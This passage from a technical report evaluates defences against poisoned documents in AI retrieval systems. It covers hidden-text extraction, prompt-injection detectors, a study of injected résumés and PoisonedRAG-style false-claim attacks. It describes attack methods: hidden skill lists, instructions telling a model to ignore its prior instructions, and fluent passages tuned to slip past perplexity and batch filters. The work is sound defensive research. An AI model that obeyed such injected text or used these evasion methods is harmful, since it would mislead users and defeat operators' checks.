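One of Prism's rules needs more testing. Office files can hold two versions of the same content, a preferred one and a fallback for software that doesn't support the first. According to Li, Prism keeps only the preferred version. In one case in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Office doesn't use the preferred version because the file sets a condition that Office can't meet. If Prism always applied the rule as described, it would in that case give the model text that Office users don't see.

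### Replacing the extractor or checking its output

An operator can use Prism in place of the existing extractor or run it alongside to check the output.

| | Replace the extractor | Check the extractor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text in the knowledge base | Prism's version | The existing extractor's version |
| Budget total | Stored as 1,000 | Reported as a formatting mismatch |
| Missing footer | Restored | Reported as an omission |
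| Swapped text boxes on a slide | Corrected by the render oracle | Missed if each box is its own line |
| Ambiguous layout | Marked as ambiguous | Reported but not resolved |

Replacement suits a knowledge base because the operator controls the loader and every file passes through it. It corrects the text without waiting for a reviewer. However, any gap in Prism's coverage carries over into the knowledge base, with no second version to compare.

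Checking suits products whose extractor the operator can't change, and coding agents, which choose their own tools for reading files. It also leaves a record of what was wrong, which is useful because a hidden certification claim is a good reason to ask questions about the sender. An operator who replaces the extractor could keep such a record by also running the old one and saving the differences.

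Many harmless files store their lines in an odd order, so neither mode can report every change of order. The checker ignores whole lines that have moved if their words are unchanged. This avoids many false alarms, but it also means the checker misses reordered words in "Client indemnifies Contractor" if each word sits in its own box.

### Tests of Prism

Prism restored the human view in all five scenarios. Li then created 28 more files, seven for each of the four problems that the static interpreter handles (hidden claims, dropped text, number formats and hidden prefixes), varying the wording, the values and where the text was stored. The interpreter recovered the human view in all 28. The three models from the earlier experiment gave wrong answers in all 84 trials with ordinary extraction and in none of the 84 with Prism's text.

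Li tested reading order separately from the 28 files, using 26 PowerPoint layouts. The render oracle found the right order in all 14 layouts with a single clear order, including eight attacks. The other 12 had features such as overlapping or rotated boxes. The two rendering programs disagreed on one of these 12 layouts, and Prism marked it as ambiguous.

Li wrote both the defence and these test files, so the perfect scores show mainly that Prism handles the problems it was designed for. The files behind *Beyond the Editing Canvas* would be a harder test because they include outdated formula results and several other differences that are absent from Li's 28.

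To measure false alarms, Li ran the checker on 193 harmless files from Apache POI's test collection. It flagged five (2.6%), three presentations and two Word documents. In several of these, the extracted text really did differ from what a person would see, for example because some text was outside the slide. The checker had correctly detected a mismatch, though nobody had tampered with the file.

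The checker flagged none of the 56 spreadsheets in the test collection, but it could well flag a larger share of a company's own files. At the rate in Li's larger sample, about four of the 56 would have had a number format that materially changed a value, which the checker is supposed to report. The test collection may contain fewer such formats than ordinary business files do. An operator can expect regular alerts about honest budgets that show figures in thousands, and will need a quick way to dismiss those alerts.

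Speed depends heavily on whether a file needs rendering. The static interpreter takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 for markitdown, and the render oracle takes about 12 seconds. In Li's sample, about 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word documents contained text boxes or drawings that might need the oracle, as did 99% of presentations. If those shares held, rendering would add the following to a batch of 10,000 files:

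| Files | Files to render | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spreadsheets | 400 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Word documents | 2,100 | 7 hours |
| Presentations | 9,900 | 33 hours |

Prism is also least complete for presentations. Its static interpreter doesn't yet support PowerPoint's text channels, although PowerPoint had more channels that expose unseen text than Word or Excel. The oracle's tests dealt mostly with order and layout and don't show that Prism would keep out speaker notes, image descriptions and shape names. For now, an operator could have a vision model or OCR read the slides and leave out the text layer. In Excel, the interpreter doesn't cover chart text or printed headers.

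Text that is technically visible but too small or faint to notice is a problem in all three formats, because the standard doesn't define what a human eye can make out. In Li's test, half-point text got past both the static interpreter and a version of the oracle that converted the document to PDF and read the text layer. The actual oracle reads the image instead and might do better, but Li didn't test it on such text. A separate check for very small or low-contrast text, like those for PDFs, would catch some of this text.

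## Deciding whether hidden text is an attack

A scan or a page comparison can show that a file contains text its readers can't see, but the operator still has to work out why the text is there. Most hidden text is harmless, and many attacks contain nothing that looks like a command.

### Hidden, instruction-like and malicious

Three properties are easy to confuse:

- **Hidden** text is in the extracted view but absent from the human view. Software can test this by comparing the two.
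- **Instruction-like** text tells someone to do something. This depends only on the wording.
- **Malicious** text is there because somebody wanted to change the system's answers in a way its operator wouldn't accept. This depends on the writer's purpose, which a reviewer has to infer from the content, its position and the sender.

Each property can occur without the others.

| Text | Hidden | Instruction-like | Malicious |
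| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invisible text layer in a searchable scan | No, where it matches the image | No | No |
| Speaker note: "Pause here for questions" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Security paper that quotes an attack | No | Yes | No |
| White list of skills in a résumé | Yes | No | Yes |
| White text in the Connecticut motion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The searchable scan shows why the definition of "hidden" refers to words, not formatting. If the OCR program misread "50 bar" as "80 bar", the wrong number is hidden in the strict sense because it appears nowhere on the page. The error should be corrected, but it isn't an attack.

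The speaker note has two of the three properties but is harmless because it is addressed to the presenter. A rule that treats every hidden instruction as an attack would flag it.

The list of skills is the hardest case. Even if the applicant has every skill on it, the list gives the screening software evidence that the recruiter can't see or question, and moves the applicant ahead of others who were open about their skills. So malicious text can be true, in which case fact-checking wouldn't catch it.

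Wording alone can't show whether hidden text is an attack either. "Delete all previous output" is ordinary advice in a manual for disk software but suspicious in a news story. For *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) built 120 pairs of passages that place the same command in a harmless context and a malicious one. Meta's PromptGuard classifier labelled both passages correctly in 9% of pairs, a ProtectAI classifier in 54%, and Rai's detector, which reads the user's question together with the passage, in 75%.

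A detector that runs at ingestion has no user question to read. On a larger test set, removing the question lowered the recall of Rai's detector from 99.4% to 98.7% and raised its false-positive rate from 2.6% to 3.8%. A check at ingestion might therefore be almost as accurate, but the same model generated both the training and the test passages, which makes the task easier than it would be with real documents.

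### Two detectors for 196,682 résumés

The best evidence about hidden text in ordinary files comes from job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ, which had removed personal details. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

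The researchers built two detectors. One, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, begins by extracting any text that breaks at least one of four rules.

| What the rule measures | Suspicious value |
| --- | --- |
| Type size | Below 4 points |
| Distance between text colour and background colour | Below 15 |
| Variation in brightness across the text's area of the page | Below 3.0 |
| Share of that area with visible ink | Below 1.5% |

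The colour rule treats the red, green and blue values of a colour as coordinates and measures the straight-line distance between two colours:

d = √((R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)²)

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, black and white are about 442 apart, so a distance of 15 covers only colours that are almost identical. The brightness rule uses the standard deviation of the pixels, which is close to zero in an area that looks blank. The last two rules use the rendered page, so they can catch text that leaves no visible mark for reasons other than colour or size. The 3-point white text in the Connecticut motion would have broken at least the first two rules.

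Only about 2% of résumés go on to the second stage, where a language model (GPT-5 in this study) classifies each suspicious excerpt as an accident or an attempt to manipulate the screening. One malicious excerpt is enough to flag the résumé. The first stage therefore tests whether text is hidden and the second tests whether it is malicious, and neither requires the text to contain an instruction.

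The second detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, gives GPT-5 images of all the pages along with the full extracted text, then prompts it to identify any text missing from the images and judge whether someone hid it on purpose. Because it has no fixed rules about formatting, it could catch hiding methods that the four rules don't cover, but it costs far more.

| | Hybrid Cascade Detector | Visual Discrepancy Analyzer |
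| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Time for the whole collection | About 75 hours | About 1,380 hours |
| Cost for the whole collection | About $20 | About $2,680 |

The Analyzer also timed out on many files, especially résumés longer than 20 pages. Mainly for this reason, only 62,029 of the 83,277 résumés from the matching product had valid results from both detectors.

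### Checking the detectors by hand

The researchers compared the two detectors on those 62,029 résumés and reviewed a sample of each kind of result. They confirmed an injection only if the text was in the file, a person could not easily see it, and it looked like a deliberate attempt to manipulate automated screening.

| Result | Résumés | Reviewed | Injections confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
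| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the Cascade flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the Analyzer flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Applying these rates to all the flagged résumés gives a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 86.1% for the Cascade and 92.7% for the Analyzer.

The detectors made different kinds of mistakes. The Cascade's false alarms came mostly from decorative text in the background colour, scraps of watermarks left by conversion software, and oddly formatted headers. The Analyzer's false alarms often occurred because GPT-5 wrongly flagged visible text as missing from the page. This difference probably explains why agreement between the two detectors was such strong evidence, unlike agreement between text extractors, which tend to share the same errors. But an operator who acted only when both detectors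 agreed would miss about 207 of the roughly 724 injected résumés that at least one of them found.

The review provides much less evidence about recall. None of the 100 unflagged résumés reviewed contained an injection, which is encouraging but statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. Among 61,151 résumés, that would be roughly 1,800 missed injections, more than twice as many as the detectors found. There is no evidence that the true number is that high, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

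For the full collection, Zhang and colleagues used only the Cascade. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%: 993 from the matching product (1.19%) and 1,037 from the applicant-tracking systems (0.91%). At 86.1% precision, about 1,750 of those are real, which is 0.9% of the collection. The researchers call the 1% figure a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some injections, but the true share is above 1% only if the Cascade missed more injections than it wrongly flagged.

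In the tracking systems, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise, and that applicants later became more afraid of getting caught. In the matching product, the estimated number of injected résumés kept growing even as the rate fell, because more people were applying.

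### Most of the hidden text contained no instruction

Data injection accounted for 90.5% of the flagged résumés from the matching product and 95.7% of those from the tracking systems. Applicants most often hid lists of skills. Others hid descriptions of jobs, professional certificates, or requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement.

Some of these résumés date from 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening. The applicants were probably trying to fool keyword searches. The same trick can work on a RAG system, which also has to find a passage before the model can use it. Hidden text that repeats the wording of a likely question can move a passage up the ranking, even if it contains no instructions for the model.

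The instructions that did appear were simple. About 28% were plain requests such as "Hire Me", and about 60% combined several well-known tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and then praising the candidate. The researchers found none of the strange-looking strings that automated optimisation produces in academic attacks. They had no data on hiring outcomes, so they couldn't tell whether any of the hidden text worked.

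Across both sources, only about 140 of the 2,030 flagged résumés contained an instruction. A detector that looks only for instructions would therefore find at most about 7% of the injections.

The researchers tested three general-purpose detectors, PromptGuard, PromptArmor and DataSentinel, on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had confirmed injections. PromptArmor asks a language model whether the text contains an injection. DataSentinel uses a model trained to be easily diverted from its task by injected instructions, and flags the text when that happens. The counts below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

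| Detector | Injected résumés found, out of 100 | Harmless résumés flagged, out of 9,900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 |
| DataSentinel | 87 | More than 9,000 |

PromptGuard and PromptArmor did about as well as a detector of commands could on these files. DataSentinel's result of 87 is useless because DataSentinel flagged nearly everything. The test doesn't allow a fair comparison between these tools and the two résumé detectors, since the 100 injected résumés were ones both résumé detectors had already caught.

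Training a detector on commands can make it worse at detecting data injection. Rai tested the context-aware detector on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a collection of fluent false claims written to mislead RAG systems. The detector caught 0.7% of them, down from 14.3% before its training.

### PromptGuard on other kinds of text

Meta has released two versions of PromptGuard, and both give very different results on different kinds of text, so PromptGuard's poor result on résumés doesn't mean that it can't recognise commands.

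Three other studies tested it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) ran version 2 on 7,504 harmless passages of 80 to 220 words from emails, web pages and software guides. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used whole résumés and research papers, with injected text made to look as if it came from someone in authority. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) used chatbot prompts, including harmless ones about security.

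| Text | Version | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short ordinary passages (Liu) | 2 | Not tested | 0.1% |
| Chatbot prompts (Shire and Kim) | 2 | 37% | 15% of those about security |
| Synthetic passages for RAG (Rai) | 1 | 90% | 69% |
| Long synthetic résumés (Liu and colleagues) | 1 | 58% | 0% |
| Long synthetic résumés (Liu and colleagues) | 2 | 100% | 41% |
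| Long synthetic papers (Liu and colleagues) | 1 | 38% | 4% |
| Long synthetic papers (Liu and colleagues) | 2 | 100% | 75% |

The same version flagged 0.1% of short passages and 75% of long papers. Length explains a little of this difference. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of passages, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag a harmless document of n passages with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 0.1% and 50 passages, that is about 5%, far below 75%. The rest probably comes from differences in the text and in how the researchers ran the classifier. A published error rate may not hold for other documents, so operators need to test the detector on harmless files from their own knowledge base, split the way their system splits them.

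Detectors can mistake harmless text about security for an attack. The best detector Shire and Kim trained had an F1 score of 0.988 on an ordinary test set, but it also flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security and related topics, taken from public collections. Even a crude list of suspicious phrases, which caught only 3.5% of attacks, flagged 23% of the full set of harmless security prompts. This suggests that security vocabulary causes many of the false alarms.

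A stricter threshold wouldn't help much. In one training run, the best detector confidently mistook 32% of the harmless security prompts for attacks, giving them a score of 0.9 or more. Adding 419 harmless examples to the training data cut false alarms from 48% to 0.1% on similar, specially written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections.

PhantomLint avoids most of these alarms by flagging suspicious words only if they are hidden.

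### CrackedPDFs and the perfect score

CrackedPDFs, a benchmark by Thienpreecha and Subramanian, contains 29,322 PDFs made from 4,983 base documents. Some are clean originals, some contain a hidden instruction, and some are matched harmless copies of the same document. All versions of a document stay together in either the training set or the test set, so a detector can't succeed by recognising a document it has seen before.

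The matched copies make the test harder. If every injected file were an invoice and every harmless file a memo, a detector could get a perfect score by recognising invoices. With matched files, it has to tell the injected version of an invoice from the harmless version.

PromptGuard received only the extracted text and caught 25% of the injected files. The hybrid detector used both the text and the PDF's drawing commands. It reached an F1 of 0.960 and scored the injected file higher than its matched copy in all 973 pairs.

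Nearly all of the detector's 78 false alarms must have been on matched copies. Its accuracy on the 973 injected files and their 973 matched copies was 95.9%, which means about 80 errors, and only two of those were missed attacks. It therefore flagged about 8% of the matched copies but hardly any clean originals, so a test with only clean originals would have shown almost no false alarms.

Another detector did get a perfect score, but the researchers rejected it. It used only the extracted text and a standard method called TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that occur in few documents. When the researchers built the injected files, they put a fixed marker, which no real attacker would include, around each hidden instruction so they could check that the text survived extraction. An audit showed that the marker and other stock phrases from the generator were among the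 words the model relied on most.

The hybrid detector received text with the known markers removed, and the audit found no trace of them among its features. When the researchers retrained it on randomly shuffled labels, its F1 fell to 0.500. The drop shows that the detector had learned something that predicts the real labels, but not that it had learned to recognize attacks. A model that relied on the marker would show the same drop, because shuffling breaks the link between the marker and the label.

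Liu found a similar problem in published benchmarks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data had included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA.

The hybrid detector also had more trouble with unfamiliar types of attack. The researchers left whole families of attack out of the training data and then tested the detector on them. It still did well on several. On acrostics, which spell out a message with letters spread through the text, it ranked the injected file above its matched clean copy in only 42% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. On instructions in microscopic characters, it ranked every pair correctly but still had a low F1. An operator doesn't have a clean copy to compare each file with, so a correct ranking doesn't help if the file's score falls on the wrong side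 of the threshold.

The benchmark also contains no data injection. All the hidden text consists of instructions, such as orders to reveal confidential data or slant a summary. The 0.960 therefore does not measure how the detector would handle a hidden list of skills.

### How many flags are false

Suppose 100,000 files arrive, 1% of them contain injected text, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector finds 950 of the 1,000 injected files but also flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags are false.

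If p is the share of files with injected text, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The next table keeps recall at 95% and changes the other two numbers.

| Injected files | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Attacks missed | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 950 | 990 | 50 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 5 | 9% |
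| 1% | 0.1% | 950 | 99 | 50 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 5 | 49% |

When attacks are ten times rarer, a detector raises almost as many false alarms but catches far fewer real attacks. In the first row, perfect recall would find only 50 more attacks, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove 891 false alarms. This is why Liu and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a paper on evaluating these detectors, both judge them at low false-positive rates.

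A detector's precision is much lower when attacks are rarer than in its test set. A third of the files in the CrackedPDFs test set contained an attack. If only 1% of 100,000 files did, the hybrid detector's recall of 99.8% and false-positive rate of about 4% would give about 998 true alarms and 3,970 false ones, a precision of 20%. Shire and Kim calculated that their best detector's precision would be 89% if 10% of inputs were attacks, 43% at 1% and 7% at 0.1%.

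The résumé detectors did well partly because attacks were fairly common. The Cascade wrongly flagged about 110 of some 61,300 harmless résumés, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.18%. Job applicants have an obvious motive to cheat, and a company's internal documents probably contain far fewer injections. If 0.1% of those documents contained one, a detector with the same false-positive rate and 95% recall would correctly flag 95 files in every 100,000 and wrongly flag about 180.

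### What to do with a flagged file

| Response | Cost if the text is harmless | Cost if it is an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the passage | Useful text may be lost | Part of the attack may remain |
| Reject the file | The whole document is lost | Its true content is lost too |
| Ask a person | Staff time and delay | Staff time, and the reviewer may still approve it |
| Keep both views | The hidden text is missing from answers until someone restores it | Extra storage and software |

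Deletion takes little effort, but it can remove essential content from harmless files. Removing the invisible text from a searchable scan leaves the knowledge base with no text from that scan unless the software runs OCR again. Removing a quoted attack from a security paper deletes the example the paper is explaining.

Deletion doesn't always stop an attack either. Liu, Jia and colleagues combined DataSentinel with PromptLocate, a program that tries to find and remove the injected passage, and then gave the cleaned text to a small Llama model. On real emails, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 23%, but on real research papers it fell only to 87%. Hidden text should be easier to remove completely than visible text, because the formatting usually shows where it starts and ends.

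Rejecting the whole file makes sense only when a missed attack does much more harm than a lost document. In the first row of the previous table, rejecting every flagged file loses 990 good files to stop 950 attacks, so it is worthwhile if an attack does slightly more harm than losing one good file. In the second row, it loses 999 good files to stop 95 attacks, so an attack would have to do more than ten times as much harm. That may well be true for a pump's pressure limit, because a wrong answer could injure someone, but it probably isn't for a canteen menu. With résumés, a false alarm harms an honest applicant whose template happened to contain some white text.

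Having a person review each flag avoids most of these losses but takes time. At five minutes per flag, the 1,940 flags in the first row would take about 160 hours. The 1,094 in the second would take about 90 hours, and roughly one file in 12 would contain an attack. People who see that many false alarms may start approving files without looking. A detector that shows the exact excerpt and its place on the page, as both résumé detectors do, makes each review quicker and more reliable.

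The last option is to put only the human view into the knowledge base and store the extracted view where the search software can't reach it. This keeps hidden text, including both the list of skills and the speaker notes, out of answers without the operator having to decide whether it is malicious. If colleagues want to search the speaker notes, someone can check them and add them as a separate, labelled field. Investigators still have the original evidence if they need to decide whether to trust the sender.

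Keeping both views depends on a reliable human view, so an OCR mistake or an unsupported feature in an Office file can still put a wrong number into an answer.

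## Testing visible content before it enters the knowledge base

To catch a false claim in visible text, a defence has to test the content itself. Suppose the pump supplier's brochure has no hidden text and gives the maximum pressure as 80 bar in ordinary black type, although the pump fails at 50 bar. Static scans, page comparisons and Prism all pass this file because the extracted text matches the page, and prompt-injection classifiers find no command in it.

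### PoisonedRAG and later attacks

Much of the research on this threat goes back to PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024. They wrote passages containing a wrong answer to a chosen question and added them to a knowledge base. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a passage works only if the search software retrieves it for that question and the text misleads the model once it is in the prompt.

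*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) cites a reported success rate of 97% for PoisonedRAG with five planted passages per question. Qian repeated the attack with one passage per question and a stricter measure of success, in which GPT-4 judged whether the answer endorsed the false claim. The rate fell to 48.2%, so the reported success rates of these attacks depend heavily on how they are tested.

Later attacks are harder to notice. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CamoDocs* that PoisonedRAG's passages contain the target question, which makes them easy to spot once somebody asks it. Qian's own attack used more natural text. Ten people with experience in language research flagged 14.7% of its passages as suspicious, compared with 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's and 7.3% of harmless ones. Qian's attack still produced the false answer for 57.5% of questions.

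Qian tested older models, but newer ones are also vulnerable. Jung and colleagues tested an attack against a range of defences. On average, it succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 55% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Four statistical tests

Several published tests look for statistical signs of poisoning in a new document. Each one relies on an assumption about how attackers behave.

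| Test | What it measures | Attack it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | How unexpected the wording is | Garbled text |
| Distance from known documents | How unusual the subject or style is | Text unlike anything in the store |
| Near-duplicate similarity | How alike the documents in a batch are | Many copies of one message |
| Frequency of retrieval | How many test questions retrieve the document | One document meant to appear everywhere |

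The false brochure is a well-written document about pumps that arrives alone and is relevant only to questions about pumps, so it fits none of these assumptions.

### Perplexity in a small example

Perplexity comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | earlier tokens))

For example, the model might give the first three tokens of a four-token fragment probabilities of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/50. The fourth token is a pump's pressure rating, and the model might assign the same probability to "50" and "80", since both are plausible ratings.

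| Fourth token | Its probability | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "50" (true) | 1/100 | 32 |
| "80" (false) | 1/100 | 32 |
| A random string | 1/1,000,000 | 316 |

In the first row, the four probabilities multiply to one in a million, and the fourth root of a million is about 32. Qian used a threshold of 50, just above the 95th percentile for harmless Wikipedia passages, whose mean was 28.4. That threshold flags the random string and passes both pressure ratings.

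A wrong number raises perplexity even less in a longer text. If the model assigned "80" half the probability of "50", replacing "50" with "80" would raise the perplexity of a 100-token passage by about 0.7%.

The test works well on attacks that produce garbled text. In Qian's comparison, a perplexity threshold of 50 flagged 94.2% of the passages from an older attack but only 8.7% of those from Qian's own attack, which were designed to stay below it. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) set their filter to flag 1% of harmless text. It caught all of their garbled attack passages and none of the fluent ones, which had a median perplexity of 33, compared with 41 for the harmless text.

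A threshold near the 95th percentile also flags almost 5% of harmless passages. The rate would probably be higher for product catalogues full of part numbers than for Wikipedia.

### Distance from known documents

The other three tests use the vectors from the embedding model. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes the simplest distance test, which scores a new document with vector x as 1 − cos(x, c), where c is the average vector of the whole collection. A document whose vector points in the same direction as the average scores 0.

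Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how the known documents vary:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the mean of a set of clean documents, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The same distance counts for more in a direction where the clean documents vary little. In one dimension, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the mean.

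*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024) reported near-perfect detection with this method in almost all its tests. The poisoned documents in those tests stood out because they tended to be perpendicular to the clean ones. A Mahalanobis detector and a second learned detector each caught only about a third of Qian's fluent passages, which did not stand out.

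*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) explains that vectors alone are weak evidence because a poisoned document and an honest document that answers the same question both lie close to that question. Detection also depends on what else the knowledge base contains. *Semantic Chameleon* notes that words such as "bypass" and "injection" are rare in general text but common in technical security documents, so the same attack is easier to detect in a general knowledge base than in a security one.

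### Near-duplicates and frequent retrieval

A near-duplicate test compares the documents that arrive together. Pathak and Sharma score a document d by its average similarity to the C documents in the batch that are most like it:

sim(d) = (1/C) × Σ cos(d, dⱼ)

With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless documents, the test caught every attack made of closely similar passages. The harmless examples were bulk uploads on a single topic.

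The last test looks for *hubs*, which are documents that appear in the results for a large share of unrelated questions. An operator keeps n test questions and counts how many of them, κ(d), would retrieve the new document among their top results. The hub rate is:

h(d) = κ(d) / n

The software rejects a document whose hub rate reaches a threshold, again set to flag about 1% of harmless documents. In *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026), the check took only about 3% of the time needed to add a document.

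*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source scanner that checks an index for hubs after insertion. It measures how far each item's hub rate is from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation, because a few extreme hubs would distort the mean and standard deviation. When the researchers planted ten hubs among about 5,000 images, nine were among the ten highest-scoring items and all ten were in the top 20.

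In another test, the scanner scored a million real web passages with no planted hubs. None scored above 10, while the planted hubs in the earlier tests scored between 13 and 17. Reviewing the top 0.1% would mean checking 1,000 harmless passages, so an operator could avoid most of that work by reviewing only passages above a fixed score.

Hubs that target one subject are harder to find. The scanner found none of ten such hubs when they competed with 15 harmless general hubs for a few review places, but it found all ten when it used only questions on the target subject. An operator with many subjects would have to repeat the scan for each one, and even then the false brochure might look just like a good brochure that answers the same questions.

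### The validation layer for SVEA

AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, is developing an assistant called SVEA for public-sector staff. In their Chalmers University of Technology thesis, *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation*, Källman and Sjödahl (2026) tested a layer that checks passages in SVEA's vector database before users can retrieve them.

The researchers used two collections of real documents, one with 16,828 passages from the Swedish government and the other with 5,537 from the national media authority. They inserted two kinds of attack: prompt injections from a public dataset, and hate speech that a language model had written into existing passages. They did not test false claims.

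The layer combined two text classifiers, one for each attack, with two anomaly detectors that used only the vectors. One detector, HDBSCAN, groups similar vectors into clusters and flags any that don't belong to one. The other, Isolation Forest, flags vectors that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

| Method | Attack | Government: attacks caught | Government: harmless text flagged | Media authority: attacks caught | Media authority: harmless text flagged |
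| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier on every passage | Prompt injection | 64% | 1.0% | 79% | 10.1% |
| Classifier on every passage | Hate speech | 57% | 1.0% | 65% | 10.2% |
| HDBSCAN alone | Prompt injection | 39% | 36.8% | 62% | 57.6% |
| Isolation Forest alone | Prompt injection | 23% | 21.4% | 9% | 8.7% |
| HDBSCAN, then classifier | Prompt injection | 28% | 0.7% | 29% | 9.6% |

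The anomaly detectors were almost useless on their own. On the media authority's documents, Isolation Forest flagged prompt injections and harmless passages at the same rate, no better than random guessing. These results are also optimistic, because Källman and Sjödahl tuned the detectors knowing which passages were poisoned.

The classifiers did much better, but the amount of legitimate text they wrongly flagged varied a great deal. If SVEA had withheld every passage that the prompt-injection classifier flagged, it would have lost about 160 harmless passages from the government and about 550, or one in ten, from the media authority. Källman and Sjödahl suggest that the media authority's shorter passages and more varied sources made the task harder. The classifiers don't support Swedish, so the researchers first translated everything into English, which may have caused some of the errors.

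The thesis recommends combining the two approaches because this is faster. Scanning all the government passages for prompt injections took about 35 minutes, compared with 14 for HDBSCAN followed by the classifier (neither figure includes translation). The recommendation is hard to accept for a check that runs before anyone can search the documents, because the combined method saves only about 20 minutes and misses more than half of the injections that the full scan catches.

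### Attacks that spread across several documents

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers, found that most evaluations of RAG defences use attacks that don't adapt to the defence. Pathak and Sharma tested an attacker who knows how the admission filter works and adds several documents, none of which looks unusual alone.

With ten such documents, the attacker took all ten places in the search results for the target question, and the model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targets. Adding the near-duplicate test and another check on the whole batch reduced the attacker's results to an average of 4.5 places out of ten. Stricter thresholds didn't help, even when the researchers allowed 10% of harmless uploads to be flagged. On a second collection, of general web text, the attacker still held 7.8 places.

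Pathak and Sharma also prove a limit for all filters that use only the vectors in a batch and a set of test questions. If A is the distribution of attack batches and B is the distribution of harmless ones, then for any such filter:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, B)

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.03, a filter that flags 1% of harmless batches can catch at most 4% of attacks. The best classifier the researchers could train caught 4.2% when flagging 1% of harmless batches.

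The 4.2% figure depends on what counts as a harmless upload. The same classifier perfectly separated attacks from batches of ordinary documents, including ones on niche topics. It failed to separate them from batches of real documents whose vectors the researchers had moved to where an attack could get past the filter. They argue that a legitimate upload on a new niche topic would look like this. That is plausible, but they don't show how often it happens. A company that rarely adds documents on new subjects might do much better.

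The claim in the paper's abstract that this attack defeats "every ingestion-time filter" is also too broad. The proof doesn't cover filters that check a document's claims against other sources or consider who sent it.

### Checking the claims

Claim-level verification has three steps.

1. **Extract the claims.** Software, usually a language model, splits the brochure into statements that someone could check separately, such as "The maximum pressure is 80 bar" and "Delivery takes two weeks".
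2. **Find independent sources.** For the pressure rating, these could be the certifier's register or the company's own test reports. The supplier's website doesn't count, because it repeats the supplier's claim.
3. **Label each claim** as supported, contradicted or unknown.

In the second step, a search for "80 bar" will mostly find documents that say 80 bar. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) therefore search Wikipedia, PubMed and Google for both a claim and its negation, then remove duplicate results.

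The labels need exact definitions. Those in *LLMpedia* (2026), which calls the last two "refuted" and "insufficient", amount to the following:

- **Supported:** the evidence states the claim, or the claim follows directly from it.
- **Contradicted:** the evidence contains a statement that can't be true if the claim is true.
- **Unknown:** the evidence doesn't address the claim, or addresses only part of it.

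A test report that the pump failed at 50 bar contradicts the brochure. A report on a different pump, or a search that finds nothing, leaves the claim unknown. *LLMpedia* includes a strict rule about this distinction in its instructions to the language model, because without it the model tends to treat missing evidence as contradiction and labels too many claims false.

Even with clear labels, the choice of verifier matters. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two verifiers to check 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool against the evidence. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were found unsupported by both. The study checked an AI system's answers, not incoming documents, but an operator screening documents would face the same problem. At those rates, 2,000 claims would produce 576 alerts with one verifier and 220 with the other.

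Looking up every statement in every brochure would also be slow, so an operator can limit lookups to claims where an error would do serious harm, such as pressure limits and certifications.

### A correction, a regulation and three copies

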